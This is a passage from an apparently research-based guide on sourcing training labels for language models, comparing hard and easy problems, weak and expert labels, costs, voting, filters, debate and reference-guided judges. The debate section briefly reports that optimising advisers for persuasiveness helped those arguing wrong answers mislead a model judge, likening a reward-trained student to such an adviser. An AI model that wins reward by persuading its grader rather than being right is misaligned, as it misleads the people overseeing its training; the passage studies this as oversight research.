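With 80% wrong answers in the hard tasks and 40% in the subtasks, the average was 34.5. All seven mixtures scored higher than the corresponding hard tasks alone, but by at most 2.4 points, and each average has a margin of error of almost three points from the choice of test problems alone. The scores for the first mixture (20% and 10%) are identical, test by test, to those for the hard tasks alone at 80%, so one of the two sets is probably a copying error. If the error is in the 80% baseline, the largest gain in the table is unsupported.

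To test whether the mixture helped only because the student saw the same material twice, the researchers trained one student for twice as long on the hard tasks with 50% wrong answers, and another on those tasks plus rephrased copies. These students averaged 33.0 and 34.6, below both the mixture's 36.0 and the 35.4 from the hard tasks without the extra repetition. Repetition seems to have hurt the student, which makes these controls easy to beat.

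Any gain may come from correct information in the subtasks. GPT-4o-mini made the subtasks by dividing up correct full solutions, so some of them reveal intermediate results. For example, one hard problem requires the student to work out that a sequence has a common difference of 2, but its subtask states this. When the solution to a hard task is wrong, its subtasks can therefore supply part of the correct one. An annotator who can't solve the hard problem couldn't divide it up in this way, and if she had the correct full solution, the developer could use that directly.

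Good subtasks also didn't make up for bad solutions to hard tasks. When the researchers added the same subtasks to hard-task solutions from different teachers, MATH accuracy was 46.8% with GPT-4o-mini, 31.2% with Llama-3-70B and 24.6% with the March Command-R. Since the subtasks alone gave roughly 34%, the developer would have done better to discard the Llama-3-70B and Command-R solutions.

### The earlier case for easy data

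Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They gave Llama-2-70B either easy or hard examples with correct labels and tested it on hard questions, including college science. Their measure resembles the performance gap recovered, but it starts from the student's own score without any examples:

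supervision gap recovered = (score with easy data − score with no data) / (score with hard data − score with no data)

Easy examples usually gave between 70% and 100% of the improvement that hard examples gave. The benefit shrank as the examples got easier relative to the test questions. On college science questions, eighth-grade examples in the prompt gave 74% of that improvement, and third-grade examples gave 57%.

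Hase and colleagues also found that when hard labels cost twice as much as easy ones, spending the budget on easy labels gave better results more often than not. They then assumed that annotators make twice as many errors on college questions as on high-school ones. Easy data became the better choice once 10% of the high-school labels and 20% of the college labels were wrong.

In the experiment by Hase and colleagues, an error rate of 20% was enough to make hard data the worse option, while He and colleagues still preferred hard data at 90%. The main reason is probably that the labels were different. Hase and colleagues mostly used multiple-choice questions, where the label is a single choice. A wrong choice contains nothing useful, whereas a wrong solution with 13 steps may contain 11 or 12 good ones. Hase and colleagues' easy data also looked weaker on grade-school mathematics problems,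 the only set in which the student had to produce an answer rather than pick one.

The amount of training also differed. Hase and colleagues used about ten examples in a prompt or at most a few hundred training items. That is enough to draw out what a model already knows but not to teach it much, and they interpret their results the same way. If the model already has the ability, it matters little whether the examples are easy or hard, as long as they are correct.

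*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) is a closer comparison, because it trained students to write solutions to MATH problems. It treated levels 1–3 as easy and levels 4–5 as hard. Students that imitated only easy solutions scored 0.8 to 3.2 points lower on the full test than students that imitated solutions from all levels. The easy problems were whole problems rather than fragments of harder ones, and the students had not already worked through a large set of them. Both differences may help explain why easy data did so much better here than in He and colleagues' experiment.

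Sun and colleagues' main proposal was to train a grader to judge each step of a solution, using step labels from easy problems only, and then use its judgments to reward a student on problems of every level. Their best student with 7 billion parameters scored 34.0%, compared with 31.4% for one that had imitated correct solutions from all levels. Reward training raised the best student's accuracy from 44.1% to 53.8% on easy problems (levels 1–3), but only from 14.9% to 16.0% on hard ones (levels 4–5).

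The grader was more useful for choosing among finished answers. A 34-billion-parameter student trained only on introductory programming exercises fully solved 6.0% of interview-level problems when it gave one answer. When it wrote 16 answers and a grader trained on the same exercises picked one, it solved 10.7%. An annotator who can judge easy solutions but not hard ones can therefore contribute without labelling any hard problems.

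### Later tests of easy and hard data

Nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison by He and colleagues, which varied both difficulty and label errors, on another student model or subject. Several later studies have tested the effect of difficulty using correct labels.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ran the most detailed of these. They measured difficulty from the published results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks, using a formula from educational testing:

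chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and a model whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance. Kordi and colleagues sorted each benchmark's questions into ten groups by difficulty, trained seven models by imitation on one group at a time, and tested them on the other nine.

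Training on one group of questions helped most on groups of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the difficulty gap widened, and the student sometimes ended up worse than before training. This happened whether the training questions were easier or harder than the test questions, so training only on the hardest questions could hurt performance on easy ones. The groups were small, with only about 130 problems each for MATH, and larger training sets might generalize better. Even so, the pattern fits the decline that Hase and colleagues saw with third-grade examples.

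Kordi and colleagues also found that people's ideas of difficulty poorly match how hard problems are for models. The number of reasoning steps in a solution had a correlation of −0.08 with difficulty for models on MATH and 0.49 on a set of grade-school problems. Studies that sort problems by school grade or number of steps may therefore have mixed problems that were easy and hard for the student, which would make easy and hard data look more alike than they are. A developer who picks easy problems by the annotator's standards could make the same mistake.

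Studies of reward training disagree on whether training on easier problems helps with harder ones. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), models trained on the two hardest of five levels did best overall, and those trained on easier levels did not improve on harder problems. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), where task difficulty depends on the size of an underlying graph, training on small instances improved performance on larger ones with every method except plain imitation, and GRPO worked best. The results may differ because applying the same procedure to a larger instance requires much less generalization than solving a competition problem that needs a new idea.

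Training on hard examples alone can also make a student too specialised. In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that process images, fine-tuning on the hard part of an image-recognition dataset raised accuracy on that dataset by 7.08% but lowered it by 14.07% on a variant of it. Examples of medium difficulty gave a better balance.

### A rule for choosing

The choice depends first on what the annotator supplies. If she gives only final answers or picks from a list, a model can learn nothing useful from her wrong labels, so the developer should give her the hardest problems that she still gets mostly right. If she grades solutions, she should also work on problems she understands, and the developer can use her grades to train a model that judges solutions to harder problems.

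If the annotator writes full solutions, the developer should have her attempt some of the hard problems and pay a specialist to count the faulty steps in about 60 of her wrong solutions. If only about 10% of the steps are faulty, the hard problems are the better choice, even if nearly all her final answers are wrong. If 40% or more are faulty, she should work on easier problems, and the developer should leave her hard solutions out of the training set. Between these values, the safest course is to train one student model on a small batch of her hard solutions and another on a small batch of her easier ones, then compare the two on hard problems with trusted answers. These thresholds come from a single student model taught only by language models, and a human annotator's mistakes may have a different effect.

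The easier problems should be whole problems, as close to the target difficulty as the annotator can manage. The developer should judge that difficulty by how often the student solves them, not by how hard they look to the annotator. Subtasks are worth adding when someone can extract them from a correct solution, but the gain is likely to be a point or two at most.

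## Deciding how many labels to buy and how many should come from experts

After choosing the problems, the developer can spend a fixed budget on a few labels from specialists, many from a weak supervisor, or some of each. The best split depends on the price difference and the weak supervisor's accuracy. It also depends on the student, because some students need very few labels of any kind.

### What specialists and annotators cost

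Mercor, which recruits contractors for AI laboratories, lists hourly rates of $60–70 for biology PhDs and $70–80 for finance experts. Fortune (2026) found a wider range among the company's January postings, from $10 for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. For comparison, Mercor's April advertisement *Data Annotator* (2026) offered $40–45 an hour for annotating and reviewing training data.

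The laboratories pay more than these rates. According to Sacra, a firm that analyses private companies, contractors receive 60–70% of Mercor's gross revenue. At that share, a laboratory pays about $100 an hour for a biologist who earns $65 an hour.

The biologist costs only about one and a half times as much per hour as the annotator. A lower hourly rate doesn't guarantee cheaper labels, because the price of a label also depends on how long it takes to produce, and GPQA's non-experts were slow as well as inaccurate. A language model is usually a far cheaper weak supervisor than a person.

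### Weak labels first, expert labels second

In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) measured the trade-off on yes-or-no questions about language, such as whether a proposed answer to a reading-comprehension question is right. They priced an expert label at $1 and a weak label at $0.10. The dollar is only a unit, since a real expert label would cost much more.

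The experiment used the datasets' correct answers as expert labels, so these labels were always right. The weak labels came from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a very small language model, and the student was Llama-3 8B. The student trained on weak labels until its score on held-out examples stopped improving, then did the same with expert labels for different questions. The held-out examples also counted towards the budget.

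For each budget, Mallen and Belrose tried different splits and reported the one that gave the highest accuracy. The label counts below are approximate because they are based on their rounded percentages.

| Budget | Share of labels that were weak | Weak labels | Expert labels | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 170 | 0 | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 650 | 0 | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 1,200 | 135 | 77% |
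| $1,025 | 30% | 420 | 980 | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 0 | 4,097 | 87% |

Guessing would give 50%. With $65, the developer could buy 65 expert labels, but these are too few to train the student properly. The 650 weak labels contain many errors, but on the whole they move the student toward correct answers. Mallen and Belrose call this the quantity-dominant regime.

At a budget of $257, the student has learned most of what it can from weak labels, so buying more of them adds little. Expert labels can still improve it, but the developer can't afford enough of them to do without weak ones. In this mixed regime, the developer splits the budget almost evenly, spending about $120 on weak labels and $135 on expert ones. At $4,097, in the quality-dominant regime, the developer can buy enough expert labels to train the student fully without weak ones.

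The boundary between the last two regimes is blurred, and the exact split near it seems to matter little. In a graph that averages five datasets, buying only expert labels is already best at $1,024. The table averages three datasets, and its best split at $1,025 still includes 30% weak labels, though they take up only 4% of the money. A variant of the method, in which experts labelled the questions the student was least sure about after the weak stage, also reached 82% at $1,025, with 90% weak labels.

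Choosing uncertain questions for the experts to label also raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at $257, but the experts had to wait for the first stage of training to finish. Putting two labelled examples in the prompt during training was cheaper and raised accuracy from 70% to 75% at $65. Weak labels were good enough for those examples. Each accuracy varied by about two points between repeated runs, so the five-point gain from the two examples is fairly convincing, but the two-point gain from choosing uncertain questions is less so.

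The budgets leave out the cost of the 8,000 correct labels that the researchers first used to train the small model. At $1 each, those labels would have cost almost twice the largest budget. A developer who had to buy them to create a weak supervisor would do better to train the student on them directly.

### When weak labels cost more

If a weak label cost $0.50 instead of $0.10, the 650 weak labels that gave 70% accuracy would cost $325 instead of $65, and the mixture that gave 77% would cost about $740. With $65, the developer could buy only 130 weak labels, fewer than the 170 that gave 60%. However, Mallen and Belrose tried three prices for weak labels and found that the overall pattern was not very sensitive to the price.

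A standard approximation from statistics gives a rough break-even point. Write "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1, and suppose that a supervisor errs at random with probability e. Her errors shrink the average label to (1 − 2e) times its correct value, while the random scatter stays about the same. Averaging n labels reduces the scatter by a factor of √n, so:

weak labels needed to match one correct label = 1 / (1 − 2e)²

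If she is right 70% of the time, e is 0.3 and it takes 6.25 of her labels to match one correct label. Those 6.25 labels cost $0.63 at $0.10 each and $3.13 at $0.50 each, compared with $1 for one expert label. On this calculation, weak labels are the better buy if they are right more than about 66% of the time at $0.10 each, or more than about 85% of the time at $0.50 each.

By the same calculation, at Mercor's rates, a human annotator who earns $42.50 an hour has to be right about 90% of the time to be worth hiring over a biologist who earns $65, if both take equally long. If the alternative is a finance expert who earns $150, she has to be right about 77% of the time. The required accuracy is lower if the specialist also makes mistakes or works more slowly. Even so, a developer who needs yes-or-no judgments would often do better to pay specialists, if enough are available.

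The formula assumes random errors. Errors that follow a pattern don't cancel out as labels accumulate, which helps explain why expert labels did better at $4,097 even though weak labels cost a tenth as much.

### Larger students and longer answers

Mallen and Belrose also tested larger student models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects that they turned into yes-or-no questions. Even 1,024 expert labels didn't reliably bring out Llama-3 8B's ability to answer these questions, but 256 brought out most of the 70-billion-parameter version's ability. GPT-4o-mini, a commercial OpenAI model, reached 92% with about ten expert labels, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted, so buying weak labels for it could not have been worthwhile.

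A larger student may therefore reach the quality-dominant regime on a much smaller budget. The evidence is weak, however, because OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o-mini to answer questions and may have tuned its service to work with few examples. The researchers also read its answers from its existing preference for "Yes" or "No", whereas the Llama models had to learn a new output, which used up some of the labels.

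It is also unclear how far these results apply to long reasoning. A student answering yes-or-no questions only has to choose between two answers, while one solving olympiad problems has to write a whole argument, and Mallen and Belrose expect such tasks to bring extra difficulties. The labels differ too, because even a wrong worked solution can be partly useful. The price ratio may also be different, because an expert needs much longer to write an olympiad solution than to judge one.

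### A thousand worked solutions

Two studies from early 2025 found that about a thousand worked solutions can be enough for competition mathematics. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 817 and *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000, both to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct by imitation.

| Study | Training set | Solutions | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | None | 0 | 16.5% | 79.4% |
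| | Random sample of NuminaMath | 100,000 | 6.5% | 59.2% |
| | OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 50.2% | 80.6% |
| | LIMO | 817 | 57.1% | 94.8% |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | None | 0 | 26.7% | 84.0% |
| | Random choice | 1,000 | 36.7% | 90.6% |
| | Selected set | 1,000 | 50.0% | 93.0% |
| | Whole pool | 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% |

The two studies report AIME scores ten points apart for the same model before training. The test has only 30 problems, so the gap is three problems. With so few problems, Muennighoff and colleagues also can't tell whether their selected set is better or worse than the whole pool. Their 95% interval for the whole pool runs from 13 points worse than the selected set to 20 points better.

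Both teams chose difficult problems. Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of problems, discarded those that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, then kept only those that much stronger models often failed. Muennighoff and colleagues removed every question that either of two Qwen models could solve, then drew from 50 subject areas, favouring questions with long solutions.

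The style of the solutions also mattered. Ye and colleagues sorted solutions to 500 problems into five levels, according to how clearly they explained each step and how often they checked their own work. Students trained on the best level beat those trained on the worst by about 15 points on the AIME and 12 on MATH-500. Training on the 100,000 NuminaMath solutions made the student worse, which Ye and colleagues attribute to reasoning that hadn't been selected for quality. Buying thousands of ordinary solutions could therefore harm a developer's model.

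Correct final answers seem to have mattered less. Muennighoff and colleagues deliberately kept wrong solutions in their training set because they wanted the student to learn a way of reasoning. A model that compared the solutions with reference answers judged only 53.6% of them correct. Training on this set still produced a large improvement, though the study didn't test whether a thousand correct solutions would have done better.

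The s1 experiments and those of Ye and colleagues show that a good teacher needs to supply only a few solutions, which is an argument for spending the money on experts or on a stronger model. They don't show that a weak supervisor would be a suitable source. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the Google model that wrote the s1 solutions, scored 60% on the AIME, far above the student's score. Ye and colleagues used solutions from human experts and from DeepSeek-R1, among others.

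Building the small training sets also took much more work than their size suggests. To select 1,000 questions, Muennighoff and colleagues generated solutions to 59,000 and used reference solutions to check which questions the Qwen models could already solve. Choosing 1,000 questions at random avoids much of this work. In their tests, a random set gave most of the selected set's improvement on MATH-500, but less than half of it on the AIME.

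The student must already know enough mathematics. When Ye and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same 817 solutions, it scored only 10.0% on the AIME and 60.4% on MATH-500. It has the same size and architecture as the newer model, but its pretraining data was poorer, especially in mathematics and code. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that their 1,000 solutions activated an ability the model had already gained in pretraining.

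Later criticism of s1 concerns its control over how long the trained student thinks, which was not used to reach the improvement from 26.7% to 50.0%. Muennighoff and colleagues made the student think longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it tried to finish, or cut it off at a maximum length. They presented the resulting rise in accuracy with length as a main result. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that the rise comes mainly from the cutoffs, which lower accuracy at short lengths, and that models show it without training on solutions like those used for s1.

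### Reward training on a single problem

Reward training can need even fewer labels. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on copies of one problem. At every step the student wrote 1,024 answers, and a program rewarded those that matched the reference answer. The best single problem, from geometry, raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one gave the same score.

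Another problem that worked almost as well is to find the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. The last step is to calculate the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.70, but the dataset's answer is 12.8. Before training, the student could usually do everything except this last step, and 57.8% of its answers were 12.7 or 12.70.

Most of the improvement came from learning how to present an answer. Before training, only 60% of the student's responses to MATH-500 put the final answer in the box required by the grading program. Wang and colleagues repeated the training on the sail problem, rewarding any answer the program could read, right or wrong, and accuracy still rose to 65.4%. Rewarding the reference answer added another 7.4 points. Learning the format accounted for a similar share of the gain from training on all 1,209 problems.

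They also changed the label on the sail problem. MATH-500 accuracy was 74.8% with the slightly wrong 12.8 and 73.4% with the correct 12.7. It was only 57.0% with 4, a wrong answer that the student sometimes gave on its own. A wrong number that the student never produced did less harm (64.4%), because training can't reinforce an answer the student never gives. A weak supervisor's plausible mistakes may therefore do more harm than absurd ones.

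The other students were all trained on the sail problem. Their average scores across six mathematics tests depended heavily on their earlier mathematical training.

| Student | Before training | One problem | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 22.0 |
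| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 |

Training on one problem improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B about 95% as much as training on 1,209 problems. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, a general model without the extra mathematical training, the figure was about 65%. Llama gained little from either set, and its scores usually began to fall within 200 steps.

The experiment was less economical than it looks, because choosing the single problem took 1,209 labels. The researchers first trained on all 1,209 problems and ranked them by how much the student's success on each one varied. Such careful selection may not be essential, however, since nearly every problem they tried alone raised MATH-500 accuracy by about 28 points or more. The exceptions were a problem with a wrong label and one that was too hard, and the student almost never earned a reward on either.

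Wang and colleagues also saved the student every 20 steps and reported the version that scored highest on the test problems. This favours every trained model over the untrained one. A developer who can't check the student against trusted answers might stop training at a worse point.

*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that an artificial problem combining several subjects did better than any natural one. The eight-problem runs by Rahman and colleagues also suggest that very small training sets can work.

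### Buying labels in stages

The number of labels needed depends heavily on the student, so the developer should find out how few are enough before buying thousands. A sensible first purchase is a few dozen expert labels for training, in addition to the calibration set. If the student does well after training on them, there is little reason to hire the annotator.

If it doesn't, and the task consists of yes-or-no judgments, the developer can buy weak labels in batches, doubling the total each time and testing the student on the calibration set. When a doubling no longer raises the student's score, the developer should spend the rest of the money on expert labels, preferably for questions on which the student is unsure. Scores on a few hundred questions are noisy, so one flat result doesn't justify switching. The developer should also keep some trusted answers out of these decisions, because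 a student chosen for its score on one set of questions will look better on that set than it really is.

A developer buying worked solutions should start with a few hundred from a specialist or a stronger model. These should cover hard problems and explain and check each step. If the student barely improves, it may lack the necessary knowledge, and buying more solutions from a weak supervisor is unlikely to supply it. For reward training, a specialist can check the answers to a few dozen problems that the student sometimes solves, which costs far less than the solutions.

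## Improving weak labels before training

A developer can try to make each label more accurate before training, since buying more labels from the same supervisor doesn't lower the share that are wrong. The developer can give annotators help while they work, have several supervisors vote on each label, or filter out the labels most likely to be wrong. Helping annotators takes more of their time, voting multiplies the price of each label, and most filters need a set of trusted answers.

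### Giving the annotator an assistant

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) reports an early trial of non-experts working with an unreliable AI assistant, a 52-billion-parameter chat model. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions with its help and a different 100 without it. One group answered questions from MMLU, which tests academic and professional subjects. The other answered questions from QuALITY about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the story.

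| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the assistant alone (best method) | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Accuracy of people alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Accuracy of people with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Confidence of people alone | 54% | 38% |
| Confidence of people with the assistant | 80% | 75% |

The human-assistant pairs did better than either the people or the assistant alone. Participants learned to trust the assistant on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. To check whether its answers were consistent, they also asked it about each answer option as a separate true-or-false question, restarting the conversation each time. The process was slow, taking almost 11 turns of conversation per MMLU question.

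On MMLU, the assistant raised confidence more than accuracy. When the researchers combined the answers of four assisted participants, the combined answers had the highest possible confidence on 84 of the 100 questions, but only 81% of those 84 were right, compared with 78% over all 100. A developer who kept only the most confident labels would therefore discard 16 labels and gain three percentage points of accuracy.

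On QuALITY, participants' confidence matched their accuracy much better with the assistant than without it. They could ask the assistant for a quotation and then search the story for it. The MMLU group couldn't look anything up, and some accepted false claims because they sounded plausible. An assistant is probably safest where the annotator can check its claims.

The trial was small, and its design may overstate how much the assistant helps. Each result comes from four people, because the researchers removed a fifth person from each group who did better unaided than the assistant did. They also showed participants the correct answer after every question, which a developer can do only on tasks with trusted answers. The assistant was not much better than the people it helped, whereas current models far outscore non-experts on graduate science questions. An annotator who overrules such a model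 may often replace a right answer with a wrong one, so the developer should check on the calibration set that the annotator and model together beat the model alone. Bowman and colleagues also cite evidence that such teams do worse when the person sees the AI's answer before attempting the problem, so the annotator should try it first.

### Letting two models argue

An annotator who hears only one adviser may never learn what the adviser left out. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested whether an opposing adviser solves this. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a QuALITY story, without seeing the story. In a debate, two copies of a model that had the story argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In the comparison condition, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time,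 and the judge could question the model.

| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate brought people close to the 89% accuracy of annotators in earlier work who could read the story. It also made people's confidence a better guide to whether they were right.

The researchers then made the advisers more persuasive by having each one write several versions of an argument and having another model pick the most convincing. With a single adviser, this made the model judge less accurate, because it helped advisers defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones. In debates, it made the judge more accurate, because it helped the debater with the right answer more. A student in reward training resembles the single adviser, since it earns a reward whenever it convinces the grader.

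Debate is attractive to a developer with few trusted answers because it requires none. But the experiment suited the method in two ways. First, one of the two answers was always right, whereas a student's two best attempts at an olympiad problem may both be wrong. Second, the judges could have understood the story but had no access to it, and a program marked every quotation that matched the text, so they could rely on parts of each argument without any expertise. An annotator listening to two models disagree about whether a theorem applies has no similar help. The results are therefore better evidence for questions about a long contract or report than for mathematics.

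### Reusing an expert's answer

An expert who writes the correct answer to a problem once can help a weaker judge grade every later response to it. If the answer costs $100 and the student writes 16 responses to the problem on each of ten passes through the training set, the expert's contribution is spread over 160 responses and costs about 63 cents per grade.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering et al., 2025) found that the quality of the reference answer can matter more than that of the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with human annotators better when given high-quality references than GPT-4o did when given model-written ones. This suggests spending on good references before paying for a stronger judge.

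When no single answer is correct, the expert can write a rubric. Model judges did well with this kind of checklist in the earlier comparisons with professionals. A reference is most useful when it takes little judgment to compare a response with it.

Even a judge that has a reference answer may ignore it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct references for factual questions with wrong ones and told 13 model judges to grade against whatever reference they had. The judges should then have passed responses that matched the false reference and failed those that gave the true answer. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o graded 98.5% of responses as instructed with the original references, 77.1% when the reference was a plausible wrong answer, and 49.8% when it was a random wrong answer of the same type as the original.

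The usual remedies didn't reliably help. Firmer instructions cut GPT-4o's loss from 49 points to 34, but asking it to reason step by step raised the loss to 66. Larger judges didn't consistently do better. However, GPT-5 lost less than three points on every set of questions, and the reasoning version of one Qwen model lost far less than the ordinary version.

An expert's reference is most valuable to a developer where it contradicts what the judge believes, but the judge may ignore it there. However, the references in this experiment were false, and a judge may resist a false reference more than a true one. Lee and colleagues also tested questions that the judge itself had answered wrongly, where the true reference contradicted its belief. The judge was about as accurate with the true reference as with its own wrong answer as the reference. They interpret this as a sign that judges follow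 references they agree with. The result also suggests that judges accept correction on questions they get wrong, perhaps because they hold those beliefs less firmly. The developer can test this by picking calibration tasks that the judge gets wrong unaided and checking whether it grades them correctly when given the expert's answer. If the answer is a number, a program can compare it with the reference instead, which avoids the problem.

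### Taking a vote

Suppose three annotators each judge solutions correctly 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. A majority vote is then right 78.4% of the time. If the three always err on the same solutions, the vote is right 70% of the time, so paying for the two extra annotators doesn't improve the labels.

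A vote can also lower accuracy. Suppose exactly two of the three annotators are wrong on 45% of the solutions, with each pair accounting for a third of these cases, and all three are right on the rest. Each annotator is still right on 70% of the solutions, but the majority is right on only 55%.

In the trial by Bowman and colleagues, the benefit of voting varied widely even though the same four people voted each time. Without the assistant, voting raised accuracy on MMLU from 57.2% to 66.0%, probably because the participants knew about different subjects. With the assistant, it added only 2.6 points, perhaps because they all picked up the same mistakes from the assistant. On QuALITY, voting added 1.4 points without the assistant and 9.2 with it. Each condition had 100 questions, so some of this variation is probably due to chance.

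These votes accounted for confidence by turning each participant's answer into a set of probabilities. Choosing B with 60% confidence counted as 60% for B and about 13% for each of the other three options. The researchers multiplied the participants' probabilities for each option and took the option with the highest product. If two people choose A with 42% confidence and a third chooses B with 99%, A scores 0.42 × 0.42 × 0.003, or about 0.0006, and B scores 0.19 × 0.19 × 0.99, or about 0.04. The confident person overrules the other two, which helps only if confident people are usually right.

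The developer could also keep only unanimous labels. Three independent annotators who are each right 70% of the time agree on 37% of solutions, and 93% of those labels are right. This takes about eight paid judgments for every label kept. If the annotators make all the same errors, they always agree, and only 70% of the labels are right. Voting needs no trusted answers, but the developer needs the calibration set to measure how much the annotators' errors overlap. Adding a less accurate annotator who makes different mistakes may improve the labels more than adding a more accurate one who makes the same mistakes.

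### Learning which labels to trust

A filter tries to identify a supervisor's wrong labels without asking anyone else. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small neural network to predict whether a weak model's answer is correct, using the model's internal activations as it finishes the answer. The network learns from a benchmark with known correct answers, then scores the weak model's answers to new questions. The student trains only on the highest-scoring answers. The method requires access to the supervisor's activations, which rules out human annotators and models available only through a commercial service.

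In one experiment, researchers trained the filter on MMLU and applied it to five other sets of multiple-choice questions. The weak model, OLMo2-1B, averaged 43.1% on these sets. A student with 13 billion parameters averaged 73.8% before training and 74.7% after training on a random sample of the weak model's answers. Training on the filtered answers instead raised its score to 80.9%, almost as high as the 81.2% it reached with the same number of correct answers.

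The benefit was smaller for students that already learned well from unfiltered labels. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen student's score rose from 79.4% to 86.0% with randomly chosen weak labels and to 87.1% with filtered ones. Keeping only the questions on which two weak models agreed worked less well, and for the three largest Qwen students it did worse than choosing labels at random.

For mathematics, the filter learned from MATH and selected a weak model's answers to another set of problems, Omni-MATH, for reward training. Only 69% of the selected answers were right. The weak model could solve just 4.3% of AIME problems, yet a 4-billion-parameter student improved on them as follows:

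| Training | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 10.9% |
| Random weak labels | 19.6% |
| Filtered weak labels | 22.0% |
| Correct labels | 22.9% |

Most of the gain came without filtering, which fits the earlier evidence that Qwen models can improve in reward training even when many rewards are wrong. The filter added 2.4 points here but only 0.6 points for a student twice the size.

On chess puzzles, filtered weak labels sometimes worked better than correct ones. A 14-billion-parameter student solved 44.1% of test puzzles after training on a weak model's filtered moves, compared with 39.9% after training on correct moves. When it was trained on the correct moves for the same filtered puzzles, it solved 43.6%. The filter had therefore picked better puzzles to learn from, so the gap between 44.1% and 39.9% doesn't reflect label quality alone.

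The filter tended to keep easier puzzles, although selecting puzzles of similar difficulty without it didn't reproduce the gain for larger students. This tendency is a risk for developers who need worked solutions to hard problems, because a filter may discard the solutions the student would have learned most from. The filter also became less reliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

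The developer still has to decide how high a score must be for a label to stay in the training set. Uzunoğlu and colleagues choose the threshold with a calibration set from the target task:

upper limit on the error rate = observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of calibration labels that pass the threshold, and δ is the accepted chance that the true error rate exceeds the limit. In their example, a 10% limit kept 16.1% of the weak labels. With δ at 5% and no errors among the passing labels, n must be about 150. If 16% of labels pass, reaching that number takes more than 900 trusted answers. The rule of 3 from the earlier calibration calculations is less cautious and needs about 30 passing labels, or roughly 190 trusted answers, if none of the 30 is wrong. Both calculations assume that the threshold was chosen in advance. Trying many thresholds and keeping the best makes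 the limit too optimistic.

### Using the student's own answer

When a weak label looks doubtful, the student's own answer may be better. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) uses ARC, a set of science questions with correct answers, to train a classifier that estimates the probability that the student knows the answer to each question. If the estimate is above 80%, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, which the method first adjusts slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

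Lang and colleagues tested this on three sets of questions, all converted to judgments of whether a proposed answer is right. With a 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor and a 14-billion-parameter student, accuracy was:

| Training labels | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weak labels | 88.1% | 80.9% | 81.4% |
| Selective use | 90.6% | 83.4% | 83.9% |
| Clean labels | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.7% |

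The gain was about 2.5 points in each case. Removing the choice between the two kinds of label lowered performance more than removing the adjustment for similar questions.

The classifier was much less useful for mathematics. It can be measured by how often it gives a higher score to a question the student can answer than to one it can't, where guessing would achieve 50%. The classifier trained on ARC achieved 89% on the SciQ science questions but only 48% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The GSM8K result contradicts Lang and colleagues' description of the classifier as generalising to mathematics. Even when trained on GSM8K itself, it reached only 69%. A developer would therefore need correct answers to similar mathematics problems and might still get a poor classifier. The classifier's mistakes are also hard to undo, because the student then trains on its own confident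 errors.

### Agreement about single steps

A model can reach a right answer through faulty steps, so a developer may want labels for each step. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) trained a step grader for biology questions without any step labels from experts. One such question is whether suppressing one gene in a certain type of cell affects the activity of another.

Six weak graders judged every step, and their majority vote became its label. Three of the graders were Qwen3-32B with different prompts. The other three were smaller Qwen models that each continued the solution several times from that step and judged the step sound if at least half of the continuations reached the true final answer.

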